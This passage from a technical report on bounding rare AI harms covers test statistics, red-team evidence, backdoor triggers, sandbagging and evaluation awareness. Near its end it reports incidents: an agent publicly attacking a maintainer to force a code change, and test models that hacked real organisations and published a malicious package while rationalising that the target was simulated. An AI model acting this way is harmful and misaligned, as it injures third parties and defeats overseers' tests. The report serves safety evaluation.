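For $P=0.9$ and large $n$, the worst rate is $q\approx1.04/n$, and the chance of harm on the next use is at most about $0.039/n$. After 10,000 clean conversations, that limit is about one in 250,000, or about 390 expected harmful conversations in a month of 100 million. The corresponding figure from the rule of three was 30,000, but that comes from a confidence bound on the harm rate, while 390 is an average over the assessor's beliefs. In the worst case behind the 390, the assessor ends up about 96% sure that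 the model never does the harm and sees a 4% chance that it does so about 10,000 times a month.

Most of the improvement comes from the 90%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Prior belief that the model never does the harm | Highest chance of harm on the next use after $n$ clean tests | Expected harmful conversations a month, for $n$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28/n | 2,800 |
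| 90% | 0.039/n | 390 |
| 99% | 0.0037/n | 37 |
| 99.9% | 0.00037/n | 4 |

When $P$ is high, the bound is nearly proportional to the assessor's doubt, $1-P$. If a developer persuades the assessor to cut that doubt from 10% to 1%, the bound tightens about as much as it would with ten times as many tests. An assessor with no belief in perfection gets no bound, because they have ruled nothing out.

The tests themselves add little in the worst case above. The 10,000 clean conversations raise the assessor's belief that the model is perfect only from 90% to 96%. A million clean conversations would raise it by the same amount, because the worst-case failure rate would then be about one in a million, and a faulty model would again have a fair chance of passing.

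For a catastrophic harm, where even one case matters, the 10,000 tests are almost useless. The assessor's 10% doubt could all fall on a harm rate of one in a million. At that rate, the tests would almost certainly miss the harm, even though it would almost certainly occur during a month of public use. The assessor's worst-case chance of at least one harm that month was therefore 10% before the tests and is just under 10% after them.

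This changes only when the number of tests approaches the number of uses. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars. If the fleet has run for a year without a failure, and the prior probability that the system is perfect was 90%, the chance of another failure-free year is above 95% even in the worst case. By the same formula, a chatbot developer would need about 32 million conversations without harm to bring the worst-case chance of any harm in a month down to 5%. Testing alone required about six billion. The prior therefore greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but it helps only a developer that was prepared to run tens of millions of them, and only if the 90% is right.

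### What could justify the 90%

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for such a belief. The same organisation may have used the same process to make similar products that turned out to be free of faults. Or it may have used checks, such as formal proofs, that experience shows catch nearly all faults.

A track record has to be longer than most AI developers have. Littlewood and Strigini consider a process that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is

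$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

To reach 90%, a developer needs eight earlier models in a row that never caused the harm. It also has to know that they never caused it, which years of apparently clean use can suggest but not prove. And the new model has to resemble the old ones in whatever respects matter. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software. A developer that retrains its model on new data and gives it new abilities is at least as poorly placed to judge how similar it is to the old ones.

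For many harms, the track record is evidence against safety. Users have found ways round the refusals of one chatbot after another, so a 90% belief that the next model will never give harmful advice would be hard to defend. "Never" is also too strong because a language model picks its words at random and gives some small probability to almost any text. The assessor could instead believe that the rate is at most some tiny value, such as one in 100 million, which would add only about one harmful conversation a month to the 390. But that belief wouldn't be enough for catastrophic harms, because a model with that rate would probably still cause the harm at least once in a month.

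A 90% belief is most plausible when something simpler than the model is there to prevent the harm. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for self-driving cars, where a separate safety system may only have to bring the car to a stop. Engineers can verify that system by conventional methods, which don't yet work for the neural network that drives the car. The permission system for the charity's donor records is similar, because an engineer can inspect a few hundred lines of code and look up how often similar systems have failed. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults, then reduce it somewhat for doubts about the data. There is no such record of verified systems for a filter that is itself a neural network.

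If one of the 10,000 conversations is harmful, the model isn't perfect, and the assessor's 90% belief that it was no longer lowers the bound. The assessor said nothing else about the rate of harm, so the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a model that does harm almost every time, and the bound jumps from one in 250,000 to nearly one. The ordinary confidence bound, by contrast, rises by less than 60%. To avoid the jump, the assessor must also have stated how bad an imperfect model is likely to be.

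Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the general problem for any number of ranges for the failure rate and any number of failures. In one comparison, an assessor who treats every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will go well. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, and assumed the least favorable distribution within each. The assessor now needed between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests, depending on where the ranges began and ended. The first prior's even spread within those ranges, which no evidence supported, had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths. With some choices of range, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

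A prior is also conservative only for a particular claim and model of testing. For example, the prior that is worst for the next use isn't the worst for the next month. All these calculations also assume that tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even slight correlation between failures can change the conclusion substantially.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes a similar worst-case search for single actions while an AI is running. A guardrail program would search the theories of the world that fit past data reasonably well for the one that gives the action the highest probability of harm. It would use that probability as an upper bound and block the action if the bound is too high. The bound is guaranteed only if the program gave the true theory some probability from the start. So far Bengio and co-authors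 have tried the idea only in toy settings small enough for exact calculation, and it remains unclear how to keep such a guardrail from blocking too much.

### How far one result can shift belief

To update the odds that a model is dangerous rather than acceptable, an assessor multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A result with a ratio near one does little to distinguish the two cases. Kaur's evidential ceiling is the furthest that any single result can move the odds for a given testing budget.

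For a clean test, let the dangerous model have harm rate $p$ and the acceptable one a rate of $rp$, with $r$ below one. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n\approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

Kaur's main example compares a rate with half that rate, so $r=0.5$. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run divides the odds on the more dangerous model by about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by 0.77, so even odds become 43 to 57. A clean run is less informative when the harm is rarer, because both models would probably pass at the lower rates.

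Setting a minimum useful shift gives a boundary. If the assessor wants a clean test to multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, and can afford at most $N_{\max}$ tests, it can do so only for harm rates above

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. A clean run of that length halves the odds that a model does the harm at a given rate, rather than half as often, only if that rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. In the running example that is 1,400 harmful conversations a month, so a clean run would barely help an assessor tell a model that does the harm 1,400 times a month from one that does it 700 times. A rich company could run ten million prompts, which would lower the boundary to about 14 a month. Comparing the dangerous model with one that never does the harm, instead of one that does it half as often, only halves the boundary.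 Re-scoring or summarising the results afterwards can't produce more evidence.

How far a clean test needs to lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want a clean test to divide the odds by 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

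Kaur concludes that, for common harms, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 for a rate of 1% and 520 prompts. But in that case both results favour the safer model. A model with a 1% rate would fail five times on average in 520 prompts, so even one failure is better than expected. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean run could outweigh proof that a model can do something catastrophic.

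The same reasoning applies to red-teaming. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole campaign breaks a dangerous model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A campaign that fails to break the model multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If a campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much. But if the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds, a failure is uninformative. If it breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns lower the odds less than one failure at 90% and 10%. Red teams usually report only the success rate $q_1$, so a reader can't work out how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

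These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure $q_1$, a developer has to test the red team on reference models known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result. A small trial also leaves $q_1$ uncertain. If the team broke nine of ten reference models, $q_1$ could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. A failed campaign would then divide the odds by 2.3 instead of nine, even if the developer knew that $q_0$ was 10%. The reference models also have to be dangerous in the same way as the model under test. A team that reliably finds crude faults may be unable to catch a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances, or that recognises the test.

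### Extrapolating from near misses

So far this report has counted each test result as either harmful or harmless, but two harmless answers can differ greatly in how close the model came to giving a harmful one. A developer with access to the model can measure this difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements to forecast failures that no test had yet produced.

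The extrapolation starts with the elicitation probability $p$ of each query, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass. The developer can estimate $p$ by running the query many times. If the unwanted answer is one specific text, the developer can calculate $p$ directly from the model's word probabilities.

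In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest $p$. To predict how high those will go, the researchers convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ and stretches out both ends of the scale. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for one in 100 and 2.3 for 90%.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

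$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the score $Q(n)$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n))=1/n$, so $-\log n=aQ(n)+b$, and

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print this last step with $\log n-b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is probably a misprint. Converting the score back to a probability $p_n$ gives

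$$-\log p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, and $p_n$ climbs towards one.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Asking each query once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but the developer can still find a serious problem by extrapolating from these probabilities. As $n$ rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

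The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line on a small batch and compared its forecast with the highest elicitation probability in a much larger batch. In most experiments, the target was one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

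Over all their combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so the worst 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. Larger tests reduced the line's average error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

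The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues treat underestimates as the dangerous kind of error because they give developers a false sense of security, so a method that tends to err upwards has some appeal. But the forecast is a best guess, and a developer who reported it as an upper bound would be wrong about one time in three. A bound would need an added margin for error, probably a large one given the size of the misses. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

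The method did better in some more realistic settings. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. In another, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was again a factor of about 1.5. The researchers say that a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does when it is free to act.

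The extrapolation depends on the line being straight. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that the highest values in large samples from many different distributions settle into one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for expecting that pattern by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it. Even if the pattern is right, the ten highest scores in a small test may not yet lie on the straight part of the curve.

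The line can also miss a separate cause of harm. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, and no test query contains it. The ten highest scores then come from the model's ordinary weaknesses and don't reflect the effect of the phrase. This is an example of Genovese and Wasserman's isolated spike, which an honest interval would have to allow for. Extrapolation gives a narrower range than the rule of three only because it assumes that whatever causes the worst failures in deployment is already visible, in a weaker form, in the test.

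The longest forecasts in the study covered just under three factors of ten. Going from 10,000 test conversations to 100 million a month takes four, and going to a year's use takes five. Jones and colleagues think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but nobody can check this before release, because the developer can't run that many test queries. Companies developing self-driving cars track how often a human has to take over. Zhao and colleagues sensibly regard extrapolating that trend as useful for planning but not as grounds for a safety decision.

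The forecasts are already somewhat useful for planning. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a red team with a fixed budget should buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A forecast of a problem is also useful however uncertain it is, because the developer can investigate.

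### Sampling where the harm is likely

Testers can also use what they know through importance sampling, which means testing more of the inputs that are likely to cause harm and then correcting for that choice. If a conversation $x$ has probability $D(x)$ in the original mix and testers draw it with probability $G(x)$, they count each harmful result as $D(x)/G(x)$ of a harm. The average of these weighted counts is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, provided that $G$ gives some probability to every input that could cause harm.

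When testers do find harms, targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of conversations they need. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million conversations, and testers find a way of sampling that makes it 1,000 times more common. In 10,000 conversations they will see it about ten times. By counting each case as a thousandth of a harm, they can estimate the one-in-a-million rate to within about 30%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million conversations for the same accuracy.

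If the test is clean, importance sampling by itself gives no gain at all. The harm could be hiding among the inputs that testers have made rarer, and the upper bound has to allow for that:

$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}\,\max_x\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}.$$

The largest weight can't be below one, because testers who draw some inputs more often must draw others less often, so the bound is never tighter than the $3/n$ from ordinary sampling.

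In stratified sampling, testers divide inputs into groups and decide how many to draw from each. Drawing more from the risky group can loosen the bound on the overall failure rate. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a risky request, and that testers use 5,000 of their 10,000 tests on those and 5,000 on the rest. If the model passes every test, the upper bound is 0.059%, about twice as high as for a simple random sample of the same size, because the testers checked only about half as many conversations without a risky request.

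An assumption about the ordinary conversations can lower the bound greatly, as it did for the election requests. If they never lead to the harm, 10,000 clean tests on risky requests alone bring the bound down to 300 harmful conversations a month. If the testers assume only that an ordinary conversation is at most a hundredth as dangerous as a risky one, the bound is about 600. This is probably the most useful kind of prior knowledge a developer can bring, because the claim is modest, outsiders can understand and challenge it, and it reduces the bound so much. The assumption fails if people can reach the harm through conversations that nobody thought to call risky. Many jailbreaks do this by presenting a harmful request as a story or a translation exercise.

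### Estimating the rate from the model's internals

All these methods examine what the model does with particular inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hope to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Their paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the idea.

It supposes that a second network, a catastrophe detector, reads the model's output and returns one for a catastrophe and zero otherwise. The model and the detector together form one large network, whose layers each turn a list of numbers into another. The researchers describe the whole distribution of inputs mathematically, instead of feeding in one input at a time, and work out approximately how each layer transforms that distribution. From the distribution at the last layer, they estimate the probability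 that the output is one.

The simplest version describes the numbers at every layer by a multivariate bell curve, with an average for each number and a correlation for each pair. A more ambitious version looks for features, meaning directions in the numbers that correspond to something the network detects, and treats the features as independent. Suppose that the detector reports a catastrophe only if 20 features are active at once, and that each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to establish by sampling.

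The method could also fail badly in this example. If the same unusual request activates all 20 features together, the probability is one in 100 rather than $10^{-40}$. The researchers would also have to assume how the features depend on each other for inputs they have never seen. They acknowledge that their layer-by-layer approach has fundamental flaws. For example, they fit the description to the network's typical behaviour, so it may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. No one yet knows how to build a detector that would catch nearly every catastrophe without also flagging a useful model's ordinary work. In the experiments that the Alignment Research Center describes, its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

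The researchers argue that even a rough estimate could help distinguish a harmless model from one that deliberately behaves well when it suspects a test but means to do harm later. The deceptive model would occasionally misjudge its situation and act too early, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A harmless model would almost never produce a complex catastrophe by accident, so its rate should be many orders of magnitude lower. An estimate wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still separate the two, although it would be useless as an upper bound on the harm rate.

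## When deployment differs from the test

Clean tests by themselves bound the harm rate only on the test distribution, not in deployment. Suppose a model does harm on only one kind of input. As Kaur points out, that kind can be extremely rare in testing and still make up nearly all of real use. The test would then probably come out clean, and nearly every conversation after release would be harmful. Running more tests doesn't rule this out, because for any number of tests, the harmful kind could be rare enough to appear in none of them.

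Nobody expects a chatbot to behave like that, but this expectation doesn't come from the test results. A tester who relies on it should state it as a linking assumption.

### What a linking assumption buys

A simple linking assumption limits how much more common any kind of input can be in deployment than in testing. Let $T(x)$ be the share of test inputs that are of kind $x$, $D(x)$ the share of deployment inputs, and $h(x)$ the model's harm rate on that kind. If $D(x)\le c\,T(x)$ for every kind, then

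$$p_{\text{deployment}}=\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)\;\le\;c\sum_x T(x)\,h(x)=c\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

The upper bound after $n$ clean tests is therefore $3c/n$. With $c=100$, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 3% instead of 0.03%, or up to three million harmful conversations a month in the running example. To get back to 0.03%, the tester would need a million clean tests.

The factor $c$ is the same ratio as the largest weight in importance sampling. In importance sampling, the testers knew its value because they had chosen how to depart from a known mix of inputs. Before release, nobody knows the deployment mix, so testers have to estimate $c$ by judgement. Logs from an earlier model can support that judgement for familiar kinds of input.

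The inequality also assumes that the model's harm rate on a given kind of input is the same in testing and deployment. Whether this holds depends on how finely the tester divides the inputs. With a broad kind such as "medical questions", a value of $c$ is easy to justify, but the harm rates may differ because a tester's questions may be tidier than a worried parent's. Narrower kinds reduce this problem, but many of them will contain no test inputs, and then no finite $c$ is large enough.

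A tester can add the untested kinds separately, as in the earlier example with 1% of untried conversations. If they make up at most a share $u$ of deployment, the bound becomes

$$p_{\text{deployment}}\;\le\;\frac{3c}{n}+u.$$

For $c=100$ and $u=1\%$, that is 4%.

Kaur measured how far two public test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from what people ordinarily ask. Kaur compared the suites with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored similarity by shared words and by a neural network's representation of the text. On these measures, the suites' prompts had a similarity of 0.18 and 0.19 to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the users' queries. By other measures, the two suites were about as far from each other as from the queries, so running both doesn't bring a developer close to testing ordinary use.

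These numbers show that a linking assumption between such suites and ordinary use needs a defence, but they don't convert into a value of $c$. They also don't show that the suites are badly designed, since both consist of harmful requests, and the election example showed how efficient testing only those can be. Kaur notes that a suite could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, which is what its designers want. Checking whether a suite is close to real attacks would take a large public collection of them. Kaur knows of none, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

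### A model that is unsafe only on inputs rare in testing

How wrong could a tester be without a good linking assumption? Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum error for testers who see a model's outputs but not its internals. The model in question is unsafe only on certain inputs, called triggers. The result uses four quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that are triggers.
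- $\delta$ is a lower limit on the share of deployment inputs that are triggers.
- $L$ is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from zero to one. If every trigger leads to harm and nothing else does, $L=1$.
- $m$ is the number of inputs the tester draws at random from the test distribution.

Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the deployment risk, there is a model for which the estimate is wrong on average by at least

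$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof, like Low's inequality, rests on two possibilities that the test may not distinguish. One model is safe, and the other behaves identically except on triggers, where it is unsafe. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test input is a trigger, and the tester then has no basis for giving the two models different risk estimates. But their true risks differ by at least $\delta L$, so the two errors sum to at least $\delta L$ and average at least $\delta L/2$. Srivastava's proof loses another factor of two, so the published bound is valid but looser than necessary.

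Suppose that triggers make up one test input in 100,000 and one deployment conversation in 100, and that every trigger leads to harm. Then $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, $\delta=0.01$ and $L=1$. With $m=10{,}000$, the chance of missing every trigger is about 0.905, and the minimum average error is $0.0025\times0.905$, or about 0.0023. In the running example, that is an error of roughly 230,000 harmful conversations a month, more than seven times the rule of three's upper bound of 30,000 on the total.

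The unsafe model would do harm a million times a month, but it would pass all 10,000 tests 90% of the time. If the tester's assumptions allow for such a model, a valid interval after a clean test must extend to at least 1%. The formula $3c/n$ gives a higher bound of 30%, because $c$ is 1,000 here and the formula also covers triggers that are more common in both settings.

More random tests help as long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero. By the rule of three, about 300,000 tests would give a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger here. If the test distribution contains no triggers, no number of random tests will draw one.

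For red teams, which choose each query in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a far weaker limit:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the example this is about $2\times10^{-6}$, a thousand times smaller than the limit for random testing. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one and a clever tester can't home in on them. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, no more common in deployment than in testing, so $\delta$ drops out of the formula. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good red team would miss a model that does harm in 1% of real conversations. Real triggers often have something in common, such as a topic or a tone, and a tester may find them by following up near misses.

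Srivastava gets the large gap back using cryptography. Suppose a model contains a lock that opens only for inputs made with a secret key. If every deployment input is made with the key, $\delta$ is one, yet no tester with realistic computing power could find an input that opens the lock. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if testers can run the locking function themselves. Because someone would also have to build the lock and supply the keyed inputs, the result is a reason to worry about sabotage by an insider or a supplier, and much less about faults that arise in ordinary training.

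Access to a model's internals changes the problem, because a tester no longer has to hit a trigger by luck. Srivastava imagines a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the model has switched into its unsafe mode. The probe's quality $\gamma$ is its sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of ordinary inputs it correctly leaves alone) minus one. To estimate the deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, it is enough to have

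$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from the test distribution and as many from the deployment distribution. The rarity of triggers in testing, $\varepsilon$, no longer matters.

This helps less before release than it seems. For a probe with $\gamma=0.8$, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.5 million inputs from each distribution. A tester who already had deployment inputs could run the model on them and grade the outputs. If the grading were reliable, about 18,000 inputs would guarantee the same accuracy. The tester also has to know the probe's sensitivity, and measuring that normally takes examples of triggers. A probe might still reveal that a hidden mode exists, which would be worth knowing even without a rate.

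### How realistic the worst case is

Srivastava says these limits apply to worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. A real model that fails on one deployment conversation in 100 would probably also show weaker signs of trouble on similar inputs. Jones and colleagues rely on such signs when they extrapolate from near misses.

Srivastava's practical examples are more ordinary than a model with a perfectly hidden fault. A developer might test a chatbot on prompts that contain little abusive language, then release it to some users who use such language in almost every prompt. Or a company might test a self-driving car mostly in clear weather, then sell it to someone in a snowy region, where nearly every trip would trigger the fault. The snow example shows that an average failure rate across all users can hide a much higher rate for some of them.

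The designers of the car can work out $\delta$ from weather records and sales figures. But if they know that snow is the problem, they can test in snow, which raises $\varepsilon$ and makes the theorem's limit much smaller. Designers will mostly know $\delta$ for triggers they have already identified and can therefore test. They can't state $\delta$ for a trigger that nobody has thought of, so the interval they report should allow for every value their linking assumption permits. The theorem is therefore useful for checking a developer's claim, though not for estimating a particular model's risk. A developer that reports a narrow range for deployment must have ruled out the two-model case, and can be asked how.

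### New uses and new attacks

Some differences between testing and deployment arise only after testing ends. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that data drift over time, that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that people find unintended uses. Anthropic cites a recent case in which an autonomous agent built with the OpenClaw software submitted a code change to matplotlib, a programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into accepting it. A test suite of single chat requests contains nothing like this, so no value of $c$ would cover it.

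Uses that the test covered can also become more common after release. Suppose testers match the mix of uses on release day exactly, and coding agents then grow from 1% of use to 20% in a year. The factor $c$ rises from 1 to 20, and the bound rises with it, although the model is unchanged. A bound on deployment harm should therefore come with a date or a list of the uses it covers.

Attackers are a harder problem than drift in ordinary use, which may be towards inputs that the model handles well. Attackers search for inputs that it handles badly, and others copy the ones they find. Suppose a trick would appear by chance in one test conversation in 100,000 but, after a forum post, appears in one real conversation in 1,000. If it always works, it causes 100,000 harmful conversations a month, and 10,000 random tests would have had a 90% chance of missing it. Assuming $c=100$ here means predicting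 how widely a successful trick will spread, which is hard to estimate from logs that predate the trick.

Developers also train their models to resist published attacks, which lowers the measured harm rate whether or not the model has become harder to attack in general. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however someone asks for it. Kaur wants developers to tell them apart by reporting how often known attacks succeed and how often attacks from new, held-back families do. This is a good test, but it is small, and even if 20 held-back families all fail, the upper bound on the share of families that would work is still 14%. That bound holds only if future attacks are random draws from the same source as the 20, and an inventive attacker's won't be.

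### When the model recognises the test

The difference can also come from the model itself. Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts resembling real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) lists later work that found the same ability in open and proprietary models.

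If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its trigger is any input that seems real. This trigger is especially bad because $\varepsilon$ is close to zero in an unconvincing test, while $\delta$ is close to one in deployment. Unlike the cryptographic lock, it could arise without anyone planting it. A model might also sandbag by hiding its abilities when it recognises a capability test.

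Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers substantially. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in various scenarios. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average answer by 13.43 points on a 100-point scale, and answers fell for all 20 models. The sentence also changed which facts in the scenario drove the answers, so a tester couldn't correct the results by adding 13 points back. However, this cue is more explicit than those in most tests, and answering a question about a hypothetical war is different from taking action.

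Other cues have had the opposite effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers presented harmful requests as hypothetical. Compliance rose by as much as 30 points in some cases. The study's measures of awareness were nearly unrelated to one another, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. A low score on one measure is therefore a poor reason to trust a test.

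Some experiments directly change a model's awareness of being tested, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested, safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed.

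The easiest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to count how often it mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, outside jailbreak tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

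For a more informative comparison, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took coding tasks that AISI staff had given Claude in their ordinary work and ran summaries of them in a test environment (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). If the task itself makes the model suspect a test, the model will be about as suspicious when a real user sets the same task, so the test remains representative. It stops being representative when the suspicion comes from the test environment. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations brought this suspicion much closer to its level in real use.

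Anthropic looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post fairly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

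Without that estimate, the 43% is hard to use in a bound. Suppose awareness affected the same share of the 10,000 clean conversations in the running example. If the tester discards those, 5,700 remain, and the upper bound rises only from 0.03% to 0.053%. But this assumes awareness is no more common in conversations where the model would otherwise do harm. Requests that invite serious harm probably look more like tests than most requests do. If so, the tester has discarded the conversations they most needed, and the 0.053% is too low.

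### When belief in a test makes behaviour worse

Several incidents in 2026 show that a model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour worse, so testers can't treat the measured harm rate as a lower limit on the real one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In the exercises, Claude models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In three incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

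The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would not be okay, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

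Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' sincere belief that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When separate copies of the model were shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. Stronger hints that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged the possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for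 a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

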